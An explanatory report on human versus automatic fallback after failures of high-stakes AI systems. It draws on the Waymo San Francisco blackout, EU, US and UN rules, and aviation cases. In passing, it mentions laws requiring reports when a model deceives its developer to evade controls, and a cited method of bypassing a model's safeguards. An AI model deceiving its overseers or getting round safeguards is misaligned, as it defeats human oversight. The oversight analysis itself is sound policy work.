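# Whether a human must act when a high-stakes AI system fails

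## What counts as failure, fallback and human action

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now drive cars, score loan applications, screen payments and help to assess patients and welfare claims, and all of them sometimes fail. In a high-stakes setting, a failure can cause somebody to lose their health, liberty, income or privacy, so designers have to decide in advance what happens next. A person can take over, a simpler program can take over, or the system can stop. One position in the debate over AI rules is that a human must always take the next step in high-stakes settings. How plausible that sounds depends a good deal on what one means by failure, fallback and human action.

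All three next steps occurred in San Francisco on the evening of 20 December 2025, after a fire at an electricity substation cut power to roughly 30% of the city and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had programmed its cars with a fixed rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. In some cases, though, a car first requests confirmation, which comes from a remote human operator, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Later that day the company told the fleet to pull over and park, and paused the service.

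Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests. These became backlogged, and some cars waited in streets that were already jammed. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, reported 829 cars in the outage area and 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes in its *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) to the state regulator. About 96% of the stoppages ended when the car drove on. In the rest, someone had to retrieve the vehicle in person, which happened at least 63 times according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

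So cars crossed thousands of junctions using the fixed rule, and the queue formed at the human step. Waymo's remedy is to give the cars more information about outages so that they cross more decisively. But more staff might also have cleared the queue. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators it has for each car, so outsiders cannot check whether it had too few.

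### Three kinds of failure

A standard definition in computer science, from Avizienis, Laprie and Randell's *Dependability and its Threats*, is that a service failure occurs when a system's service deviates from correct service. They also count it as a failure when the system did exactly what its specification required but the specification described the task badly. This matters for AI because nobody writes a full specification for a system that learns from examples.

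This report uses a slightly wider definition of failure. A system fails when it gives a wrong or harmful output, gives no output, or meets a case it cannot handle. What happens next depends mostly on whether a person or any part of the system can detect the failure.

A visible breakdown is the easy case. The outputs stop, or they are so absurd that nobody would act on them.

In recognised uncertainty, the system's own confidence measure falls too low for it to proceed. The cars that sent confirmation requests were in this condition. In a design pattern Microsoft publishes for it, developers choose a confidence threshold, and when the system hits that threshold it hands the task to a human or to another automated method, such as an older technology or a simpler version of the same model. The common pitfalls it lists include a fallback that starts too late to help and a hand-off signal that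 the person does not notice. Recognised uncertainty need not involve an error, since a car that waited at a dark signal might have crossed safely.

Silent failure, in which a system keeps running normally while its outputs are wrong, is the hard case. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) gives a hypothetical example from lending. A bank uses a model to decide on credit applications, then moves into a new customer segment whose applicants don't resemble the people in the model's training data. The model still scores every application on time and every availability indicator stays normal, but its estimates for the new customers become less and less accurate. A bank that measures failure by downtime records no failure. Shelby calls this "grey failure", a term from distributed computing for a component that is neither fully working nor fully broken, and thinks AI makes it the normal case. The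 paper has no count to support that judgement, but the mechanism is hard to dispute.

A rule about what happens after a failure takes effect only once something detects the failure, whether the fallback is a person, a program or a stop. To catch the drifting credit model, the bank has to monitor who is applying and how well the scores match actual outcomes, and it has to decide beforehand how much deterioration counts as failure. Shelby suggests running the model on test cases with known answers and setting thresholds that trigger the fallback. Even then, detection can be slow. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only months or years later, and it never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid. If the model belongs to an outside supplier, who may change it without notice, the bank has even less information.

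Detection can also come too late when a failure unfolds within seconds. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes the March 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian with an employee at the wheel. The software first registered the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds, and predicted a collision with 1.5 seconds left. The driver was nominally the fallback throughout, but was looking down and got the first warning 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about human reaction time.

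### Fallback, and three things that resemble it

A fallback is what takes over, or the state the system enters, after a failure is detected. The CCAM taxonomy's *Driving automation fallback* (2025) reproduces an international standard's definition, in which either a person takes over the driving or the automated system brings the car to a "minimal risk condition". Either response is triggered when the system fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for. A human fallback can also fail and then need its own fallback. The British Standards Institution (BSI) covers this case by adding a third trigger, a driver who does not respond to a request to take over.

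People often run fallback together with oversight, override and appeal, and the bank makes it fairly easy to separate them.

An analyst who checks the credit model's scores every day, whether or not anything has gone wrong, exercises continuous oversight. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter that covers medical devices, calls this supervisory control, in which the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in. The chapter distinguishes it from direct control, where the system stops after each task and waits for the user, and from no control, where nobody can step in soon enough. Oversight begins before a failure and may be how the failure is detected.

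A loan officer who disagrees with a model's score and reverses it is using a manual override. The officer can do this without an alarm, even if the model is working perfectly. San Francisco's firefighters do something similar when they move a Waymo car away from a fire after the company releases it to them.

If the scores cross the bank's threshold, sending applications to human underwriters or to an older program with fixed rules is a fallback. Shelby treats both as legitimate ways to keep the service running, provided they exist in practice and not only in a document.

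An appeal comes last, when a rejected applicant asks the bank to look again. By then the decision has taken effect, and the applicant may have lost the flat the loan was for. An appeal can correct the outcome for that applicant, but it doesn't change how the system handles the next application.

Stopping may be a less safe fallback than most people assume. A safe state is a condition in which the failed system does no further serious harm while it waits. In driving, the counterpart is the minimal risk condition, which Stanford CIS (2022) describes as basically the vehicle coming to a stop when a trip cannot or should not continue. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*) has pressed for years for a minimum standard that a stop must meet to qualify. On the industry's 0-to-5 scale of driving automation, a level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself,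 while a level 3 system may depend on a human driver who is ready to take over. Smith says that a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it simply pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for remote help, which a human driver would not do.

The blackout supports his view. Some robotaxis blocked others, so a halt that might have been tolerable for one car became gridlock for a group. The University of York's *Handling change during operation* describes a similar problem in a study of a robot that shared its workspace with people. The most dangerous situations arose during and after the robot's emergency states, and most of these states followed interactions that had posed no danger. The experiment's safety rules were strict enough that nobody could be harmed, so it is evidence about when hazards cluster, not about injuries. Whether stopping is safe depends on where the system stops, for how long,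 and who is waiting behind it.

### Where the question comes from

The choice between a human and an automatic fallback has a fairly exact source in European policy, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), which advised the Commission, presented the guidelines on 8 April 2019. They set out seven requirements. Human oversight falls under the first, "human agency and oversight", and a fallback plan in case something goes wrong falls under the second, "technical robustness and safety", along with accuracy and reliability.

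In the detailed text, the experts wrote that under a fallback plan the system can either switch from a statistical procedure to a rule-based one or ask for a human operator before it continues. The two were therefore alternatives from the beginning. The experts also wrote that greater risks call for stronger safety measures, and that the risk depends on what the system is capable of. But in that passage they did not reserve the human operator for the graver risks, or say which of the two measures is stronger.

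The AI HLEG's draft of December 2018 put more emphasis on human intervention. It included "more or earlier human intervention" in good governance of AI autonomy, depending on the system's impact on society. The degree of intervention therefore still varies from system to system. The passage also concerns oversight in general, and "earlier" may well mean before anything has failed. These documents offer some support for a strict requirement that a human act, but they do not contain one. The guidelines were also voluntary. The group turned them into a self-assessment checklist in 2020, and binding rules came later, with the EU AI Act.

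### How much the person has to do

Requiring a human operator can mean anything from having someone tap a button to an hour of joint work. Chiodo and colleagues offer a way to grade the human's involvement using oracle machines, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause at certain points, send a question to an outside source, and continue with the answer. In their version, the outside source is a person.

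Their test for whether the person makes a difference is useful. They call a question a "real query" only if the computation can branch at that point depending on the person's answer, and the branches do not all lead to the same set of possible outputs. An emergency stop does not count, because it ends the computation without any output. They then sort set-ups by the number of real queries.

The paper calls a setup "trivial monitoring" if the machine makes no real query to the person, who can only let it proceed or halt it. Mathematically, the machine then computes a function that does not depend on the person. In "endpoint action" (a "many-one reduction"), the machine makes exactly one real query, then halts and outputs the person's answer. In "involved interaction" (a "Turing reduction"), it makes more than one, possibly with no limit fixed in advance. A route planner, the paper's example,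 fits the first category if it offers the driver one route to accept or reject, the second if it offers several routes to choose from, and the third if it works out the trip with the driver step by step, from the departure time to the number of stops.

They think involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety, because people learn something about what the machine is doing from each real query. But they acknowledge that long exchanges tire people and let their biases accumulate, and that the more closely the human and the machine interact, the harder it is to establish afterwards which of them caused the harm.

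The number of real queries is a limited measure of human control. Twenty yes-or-no questions are formally equivalent to a single choice from a list of 2<sup>20</sup> options, a little over a million, but as Chiodo and colleagues point out, a person can manage the questions and not the list. A real query also guarantees only that the answer could matter, so somebody who approves everything can face real queries all day and contribute nothing.

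If a mandate requires a human to act after a failure but doesn't specify what the human must be able to change, all of the following arrangements would satisfy it. Suppose a car waits at a dark signal. If the remote operator can only confirm or leave the car standing, the grading counts this as trivial monitoring, however conscientious the operator is. If the operator can pick another path for the car, it counts as at least endpoint action. Smith speculates that during the San Francisco jams, the operators may have been answering while the cars' software rejected every answer as unacceptable. In that case, there was a person in the loop but no real query.

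### The claim and its three versions

The universal claim is that for every AI system in a high-stakes setting, and for every failure that comes to light, the first thing to take effect afterwards must be a person's decision or act. It excludes silent failures because nobody can act on a failure they don't know about. A single high-stakes case in which an automatic step ought to come first is enough to refute the claim. Many people who say that a human must act probably mean something less demanding. This reference distinguishes three versions, using its own labels rather than terms from law or engineering.

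1. The human-first rule: after a failure, nothing further may take effect until a person acts.
2. The human-restart rule: the fallback may be automatic, but only a person may return the system to normal operation.
3. The human-available rule: anyone affected can reach a person with power to correct the outcome within a set time.

The human-first rule turns the universal claim into a mandate. Read fairly, it lets the system hold still or stop where it is, and forbids anything more. A bank can simply hold a loan decision, but a moving car must either brake or keep rolling. Read literally, the rule would make even braking wait for a person, which can hardly be what anyone intends.

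A system that meets the strictest of the three rules does not automatically meet the other two. Suppose a driverless car is at an unlit traffic signal, its confidence has dropped too low for it to cross, and the regulator has set a ten-minute limit for reaching somebody who can get it moved. Here are three ways to build the car and staff the company behind it.

| What happens after the failure | Human-first | Human-restart | Human-available |
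|---|---|---|---|
| The car halts in its lane until a remote operator releases it. Callers to the company wait 53 minutes. | Met | Met | Breached |
| The car drives to the kerb and parks by itself. Only staff can send it out again. Callers get through in five minutes. | Breached | Met | Met |
| The car crosses under the four-way-stop rule and later resumes normal driving by itself. Callers get through in five minutes. | Breached | Breached | Met |

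The first row is close to what happened in San Francisco. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold, according to SFMTA. A design can require a human to act first after every failure and still leave an ambulance crew with nobody to talk to, because the person the rule protects is not the person who needs help. "Strict" and "weak" describe how tightly each rule binds the system just after a failure, and they are a poor guide to how much the rule helps the people around the system.

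The order changes again when a failure is silent. While the credit model drifts and no alarm sounds, nothing triggers the human-first or human-restart rule, so the bank can comply with both for a year while turning away people who would have repaid. The human-available rule does not depend on an alarm. A rejected applicant can complain on the first day, and a reviewer who sees enough such complaints may notice the drift before monitoring detects it. But the applicant must first suspect that something is wrong, and a refusal letter looks the same whether or not the model is working.

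## What current rules require when an AI system fails

Lawmakers do not use the terms human-first, human-restart and human-available, so matching a law to one of them takes some interpretation. The match depends largely on what triggers the duty, whether anything may take effect before a person acts, and whether a person must act or only be able to. Several laws reputed to put a human in charge require only that a human be able to step in.

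### The EU AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including the credit scoring of individuals. AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the product-safety laws listed in Annex I. The Act leaves cars almost entirely to vehicle law.

People who say that Europe requires a human in the loop usually mean Article 14. As worded on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, it requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to bring the system "to a halt in a safe state" with a "stop" button or an equivalent.

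These duties require that humans be able to act. Suppose the bank's credit model drifts and its monitoring raises an alarm. Article 14 requires that an analyst be able to stop the model, but does not require the analyst to stop it. The bank may also program an older, fixed-rule scorer to take over before the analyst has read the alarm, or let the model return to service automatically. Article 14 therefore imposes none of the three rules. Article 26(5) comes closer to a duty to act, because it requires the deployer (the organisation using the system) to suspend use once it has reason to think the system presents a risk. But it does not specify whether a person or a program must carry out the suspension.

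Article 14 does require people to act first in remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. This resembles the human-first rule, except that it applies to every match, whether or not anything has gone wrong. That is an advantage because a false match is usually a silent failure, which a rule triggered by an alarm would miss.

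The check has two large gaps. It covers only people the system identifies, so if the system overlooks somebody on the list, nobody reviews the miss. It also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum wherever it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Those are the settings in which a false match is most likely to deprive somebody of their liberty.

Article 15 of the Act, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, covers fallbacks without mentioning a person. Providers may achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". A second model, a simple rule or an automatic shutdown would all fit that description. The 2019 ethics guidelines offered a rule-based procedure and a human operator as alternatives. The Act keeps both, in separate articles, and like the guidelines does not rank them.

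Neither article binds high-risk systems yet. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and was to apply in stages, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk stages from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The regulation's recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) reasonably concludes that Article 14 is a model for safe interruption, not proof that every application must already meet it.

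The European Union also narrowed which systems will have to comply. Under the new recitals, an AI component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Components intended solely for convenience, efficiency or user assistance do not count. The provider determines the intended purpose, so a company has some influence over whether its own component needs a stop button.

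Even after 2027, the Act will give no public authority the power to press the stop button itself. That power belongs to the deployer and its overseers, as the legal scholar Oren Perez notes in *The Law of Stop* (2026). Authorities can order an operator to fix, withdraw or recall a non-compliant system, and a recall can include disabling a system already in use. The operator may have up to fifteen working days to comply, which is far too long for a failure that unfolds in minutes, though it may be adequate for a credit model that has drifted for months.

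### A person on request

A loan applicant in the EU can already ask for a person to intervene in an automated decision, without waiting until 2027. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018, and its Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still make such decisions where a contract requires them or the person has explicitly consented. In those cases the person has the right to "obtain human intervention", express their point of view and contest the decision.

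This is close to the human-available rule. The decision takes effect first, and a person intervenes if the applicant asks, without the applicant having to show that anything failed. The GDPR gives a company one month to respond to a request, which it can extend by two months for complex or numerous requests. European data protection authorities have interpreted human intervention to mean a review by someone with the authority and capability to change the decision, which excludes a clerk who can only read out the result.

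Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so the right to human intervention exists only where no human took a meaningful part in the decision. This gives a company an incentive to put a loan officer at the end of the process and argue that Article 22 no longer applies. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Article 22 also leaves a gap for welfare claimants. A member state can authorise automated decisions by law, and that law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not explicitly list human intervention among them.

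The AI Act will add a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in certain decisions, but not a right to have somebody reverse them.

In the United States, the clearest statement of the same idea never had legal force. One of the five principles in the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* was "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback". It said people should have "access to timely human consideration and remedy by a fallback and escalation process" if a system failed or made an error, or if they wanted to contest its effects on them. This wording lets affected people call on a human but does not require human review before the system acts.

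In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, issued a binding memorandum, M-24-10, that required federal agencies to identify decisions that AI could not make without additional human oversight. Where immediate human intervention was impracticable, agencies had to install a fail-safe. The memorandum is unusual among the rules considered here because it puts human intervention first and treats the automatic fail-safe as a substitute.

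OMB replaced that memorandum in April 2025 with M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. M-25-21 requires agencies to ensure suitable human oversight and, when practicable, "an appropriate fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm". The fail-safe requirement is no longer limited to cases where a human is unavailable. Agencies must also give people affected by a decision timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. In this report's terms, M-25-21 combines an automatic fallback with a qualified version of the human-available rule. It sets no deadline for "timely" review, and agencies can waive the requirements.

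The 2025 change also removed a federal duty to give notice. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) uses this to argue that, where the harm warrants it, lawmakers should turn agency duties into rights that affected people can enforce through a complaint or a lawsuit. The argument is especially strong for human review, because people who do not know that a program was involved have less reason to ask for it.

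Texas imposes a much stricter rule on a narrow class of decisions. Its insurance code, which Perez cites, bars the reviewers who decide whether an insurer should cover a treatment from using an automated system "to make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". A reviewer who merely signs a refusal drafted by a program would seem to breach the words "or partly". The quoted sentence does not stop a program from approving a claim. Like the EU's two-person check, the requirement that a human decide refusals applies whether or not anyone has noticed a failure.

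### Cars that cannot wait for an answer

A moving car needs some response within seconds of a failure, so driving regulators have had to specify what happens when the human does not respond. General AI laws mostly do not cover this.

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two texts on automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US endorsed the framework, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent human driver. They must also run audited safety management systems throughout its life, according to UN News (2026).

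The vote did not put the rules into force. A notice the United Nations (2026) sent to governments on 30 July still describes No. 185 as a draft. It becomes law for the participating countries unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The companion text does not bind manufacturers by itself. According to the US road-safety agency's *Notice and Request for Comment* (NHTSA, 2026), each signatory is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of a global technical regulation, and a country that finds it cannot do so gives written notice of the reason.

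According to Autocrypt's *The UN GTR for ADS*, the two texts divide automated driving features into two classes. An ADSF-1 feature needs a fallback user, someone in the vehicle who will take back control on request. An ADSF-2 feature does not need one, and a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel would belong in this class.

When a car with an ADSF-1 feature reaches a situation it cannot handle, the regulation requires it to ask the user to take over. The car must verify that the user is ready before it transfers control, to prevent confusion over who is driving. If no user is available or the user does not respond, the car must reach a "mitigated risk condition", the UN counterpart of the minimal risk condition. An ADSF-2 feature cannot rely on a user, so it must reach that condition without one.

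The person in an ADSF-1 car therefore gets the first chance to act, but the car keeps driving during the request and stops by itself if the request fails. This contradicts the human-first rule, even when the rule is read loosely. The rule permits holding still, but a car on a motorway may have to change lanes and find a shoulder before it can stop safely. The standards body SAE made a related point in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), its April proposal to correct a draft of the official guidance. Under SAE's wording, features of both classes must aim to stop in a safe location, in compliance with traffic rules, when the car leaves the conditions it was designed for.

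The regulation is less complete than this summary suggests. Document lists on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, show that governments were already proposing amendments in October 2026. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, with the European Transport Safety Council, want the text to state that if the user is not suitably engaged when the time runs out, the car must abandon the handover and go to a mitigated risk condition. They also want the car to keep safe control until the handover is complete, and to judge readiness by whether the user is physically in a position to operate the controls. The current test includes contact with the steering wheel, which a person can maintain while half asleep.

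Two other October proposals seem to address the kind of failure seen in the San Francisco blackout. The European Commission suggested requiring an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. The UK raised the possibility of new requirements for how a car performs when the remote support it expects does not arrive. Neither proposal is law. Under the adopted text, the manufacturer apparently decides in its own safety case what a robotaxi should do when its request joins a long queue.

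Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has much the same effect through national law. Under the Act, the request to take over is a "transition demand", and the person who must respond is the "user-in-charge". To be authorised, a feature that makes such demands must keep driving safely and legally during the transition period, which must be long enough for the person to prepare and take control. The car must also be able to deal safely with the situation if the person never takes control.

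The Act also sets out who is legally responsible, which the UN texts leave to national law. While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for how it drives. This immunity ends when the transition period ends, even if the person has not touched the controls. At that moment the human becomes answerable for the driving, but the car must still prevent a crash. The authorisation rules require an automatic fallback in case the human fails, although the liability provisions alone could suggest that the law relies on the human.

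### Who may start it again

The human-restart rule concerns who or what decides when a stopped car may move again. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, compared European, German, Swiss and US requirements and found that none specifies in detail how a car should get from its minimal risk condition back into traffic or to a repair shop. Their article deals with privately used cars, but it also matters for robotaxis, which spent much of the San Francisco blackout stopped and waiting to move again.

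Under the EU's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a car may leave its minimal risk condition only after confirmation that the cause has gone. Kröger and Brettin report that this confirmation can come from the car's self-checks, from an on-board or remote operator, or from both. Because self-checks suffice, EU law does not require human involvement in the restart. Under the international standard ISO 23793-1:2024, however, resuming operation after such a stop "shall always require human interaction with the system". A standard binds manufacturers only where a law or contract requires them to follow it.

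German and Swiss rules define the remote operator's job more exactly. The operator checks the manoeuvres the car proposes for returning to traffic, and accepts one or chooses among several. Only choosing among several is a real query in Chiodo and colleagues' sense. In Germany the operator may also have to suggest a different manoeuvre if the stationary car prompts the operator for one, but the car carries it out only if its software accepts it. The system that failed can therefore still override the legally required operator, unless the operator deactivates it. Smith suspected that something like this happened to Waymo's operators.

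Kröger and Brettin list nearly thirty reasons why a car might have stopped, from flash ice to a passenger's interference, and doubt that a remote operator can reliably tell which of them still applies. They think it is technically feasible to do without the operator, within limits, but consider outside help indispensable while such cars are new. Their argument therefore supports requiring a human restart, but only temporarily. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the defects that the UK listed in the new UN texts in October include the lack of any provision for reactivating a system after a fault clears.

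### How rarely the law requires a stop

Perez searched forty instruments that govern AI for stopping rules. The instruments came from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, as well as international bodies, standards organisations and companies. He counted three kinds of binding requirement: a public authority's power to order a halt, a private party's duty to carry one out, and a duty to build the system so that it can be halted. Only seven instruments contain any of these. They are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Korean framework acts, Vietnam's AI law, and two sets of Chinese measures, one on generative AI and one on humanlike companion services.

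The share is low partly because of what he counted. Thirteen of the 40 are American state laws on companion chatbots, and they address much the same problem. Counting them as one would give seven out of 28. Another nine are technical standards or corporate frameworks, few of which could bind anyone. He also left out laws on activities that existed before AI, such as vehicle codes, which contain the most developed fallback rules.

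Only three of these rules, those of the EU, Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system while it is running. The others apply to a service or to someone's permission to use a system. In California, for instance, if a licensee modifies a generative AI system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-made, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Other licensees can keep using the system.

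Korea's older framework act lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because the power is spread across the central government with no dedicated body to support it. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to respond to a serious incident by fixing, suspending or recalling the system, and lets the authorities order a suspension themselves. Perez considers it the most complete national allocation of responsibilities in his sample, but it does not require a person to act before an automatic safeguard does.

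The United States has no AI-specific law for halting a running system. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but neither authorizes anyone to interrupt the model. The AI Kill Switch Act, which was introduced in Congress in July 2026 but has not passed, would require large developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it.

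The government has nevertheless forced one stop, using export controls. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages and was complete by 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the method of bypassing its safeguards that the government had cited. Perez points out that laws on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this kind of evidence-based restart. None of the forty instruments fully specifies when a system may resume.

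### How far any law adopts the universal claim

None of these regimes requires a person to act before anything else takes effect every time a high-stakes system fails. The UN driving rules and the British Act require the car to act without its user if the user does not respond, so a car that waited indefinitely would be illegal.

The EU's two-person check and the Texas ban on automated refusals come closest to the human-first rule. Each applies to an output that can safely wait (a face match in the EU, a denial of cover in Texas) and requires human judgement every time. Lawmakers therefore did not have to define failure or rely on anybody to detect it. A supporter of the universal claim could see this as a better design than the claim itself, at least for decisions about people. However, it takes more staff time, because staff must review correct outputs as well as wrong ones.

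The human-restart rule appears in full only in a technical standard. Rules similar to the human-available rule are much more common, but they usually apply only under certain conditions. The GDPR's version covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and the federal memorandum provides for review only "when appropriate".

Current law is limited evidence of what the law should be. Some of these rules are not yet in force, and lawmakers wrote several of them without considering what should happen after a failure. The driving rules deserve more weight because their drafters considered what should happen when the human does not respond, and decided that the machine had to act. Anyone who claims that a human must act in every high-stakes failure would have to show that the drafters were wrong about cars, or else narrow the claim and explain which failures are different.

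## The case for requiring a human

No law described so far requires a person to act first after every failure of a high-stakes system. Lawmakers may be wrong about that, and there are four serious arguments for being stricter, though they do not all support the same rule. First, a person is less likely than a backup program to share the failed system's flaw. Second, a person copes better with situations nobody foresaw. Third, somebody has to answer for what happens next. Fourth, people have a right to a hearing from someone who can understand them.

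### Independence from the failed system

The argument from independence runs as follows.

1. A fallback protects people only if it still works when the main system has failed.
2. An automatic backup often shares the main system's data, design or blind spots.
3. A person is less likely to share them.
4. So after a failure, a person should decide what happens next.

Few dispute the need for separation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of civilisational risk, includes the same condition in its account of control, requiring that fallback capacity stay sufficiently independent of the failure it addresses. If the bank from the earlier example replaces its drifting credit model with an older version trained on the same borrowers, the older version's scores for the new customers will probably be inaccurate too, because neither version was trained on them.

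*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) applies the point to society as a whole. By late 2025, three companies supplied an estimated 88% of the market for business access to language models. As organisations hand decisions to a few similar models trained on overlapping data, they start to make the same mistakes. For example, a hundred banks that use the same model may all wrongly reject the same applicants, whereas a hundred loan officers would misjudge different ones.

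The argument's weakest part is its assumptions about people. Someone who learns about a situation only from the failed system's screen inherits its errors, and colleagues who rely on one another do not provide independent checks. Chin and colleagues themselves cite the "Tank Day" promotion that Starbucks Korea launched in May 2026, on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that a generative AI tool had allegedly produced. Seven people reportedly took part in a four-stage approval process. Some signed off without opening the attachments, nobody flagged the historical sensitivity, and someone reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval.

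A defender can reply that the person needs a separate source of information, such as the applicant's payslips instead of the model's score. This is right, but the benefit then comes from the source, and a program that read the payslips would be just as independent. The argument therefore favours a human only where the human knows something that nobody has given to a machine. This is common, because people know a great deal that no one has entered into a database.

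### Situations nobody foresaw

Designers write automatic fallbacks for the failures they can imagine. According to the argument from novelty, testing removes most of those failures, so the serious ones that remain in a mature system tend to be ones nobody imagined. Fixed rules work worst in these cases because designers wrote them for other situations. A person can reason from general knowledge, so on this argument a person should decide.

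The standard example is Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983. The computers indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov judged the alarm false and told his superiors so. According to Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm*, his main reason was that a real attack would have come as a barrage. He also doubted the satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing unusual.

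Two of these reasons illustrate independence as well as novelty, since neither American strategy nor the radar depended on the satellites. But the radar was a machine too, and a program that required the satellites and radar to agree would also have rejected the alarm. Only the thought about the barrage clearly needed somebody to ask whether the report made sense.

Petrov was one safeguard among several, so the popular claim that he prevented a nuclear war is probably too strong. The alarm also went up the chain of command automatically, and at least three higher levels would have assessed it. Soviet forces at the time planned to retaliate only after an attack, and would have waited for nuclear explosions before launching anything. Petrov's decision still took courage, because he did not know how the night would end.

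Qantas flight 72 is better documented. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began to send false readings. These included the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The flight computers normally averaged this angle from two of the units. If one of those two differed sharply from the others, they used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) explains that this method was very effective but could not handle false spikes that came 1.2 seconds apart. When such spikes arrived, the computers pushed the nose down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, and 12 people were seriously hurt.

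The other two units worked normally throughout the flight. Airbus had installed three so that the aircraft could survive the loss of one, but the readings from all three went through the same flawed logic. The failure was the kind that the argument from novelty predicts, because peer reviews, a safety assessment and simulations had all missed the flaw, and the faulty unit's self-tests were not designed to detect this type of error.

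The captain was already flying by hand when the aircraft dived, and he could do nothing to stop it. The autopilot had disconnected two minutes earlier. The speed and altitude on his display were fluctuating, so he relied on the first officer's display and the standby instruments, which were steady. When the nose dropped he pulled back immediately, but according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau the controls did not respond for about two seconds. The false command itself lasted less than two seconds.

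The crew contributed most afterwards. Warnings appeared faster than they could clear them, and they concluded that the messages were no longer useful. A second, milder dive had convinced them that more might follow. The captain flew on the standby instruments without autopilot or automatic thrust, and landed at Learmonth about 50 minutes after the first dive. Airbus had not yet issued procedures for this fault, so the crew had to work out for themselves what to trust. However, the investigators considered it very unlikely that the software flaw could have caused anything worse than it did.

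These two stories are famous because a person did well in each, so they can't show that people generally make the better fallback. A single correct call doesn't show good judgement either, since a program that dismissed every missile warning would also have been right on 26 September 1983. A fair comparison requires knowing how often people decide correctly after failures of a given kind, and how often the best automatic fallback does. Neither story provides either rate. When somebody wrongly overrides a machine, investigators tend to classify the result as human error, and when a computer correctly discards a bad reading, usually nobody reports it. Flight 72 was the only known flight on which this flaw caused a dive, in more than 28 million hours flown by Airbus aircraft of this family.

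The stories do show that people can still be needed when a system has a well-designed automatic fallback, because a person can sometimes use knowledge that the designers never thought to build in.

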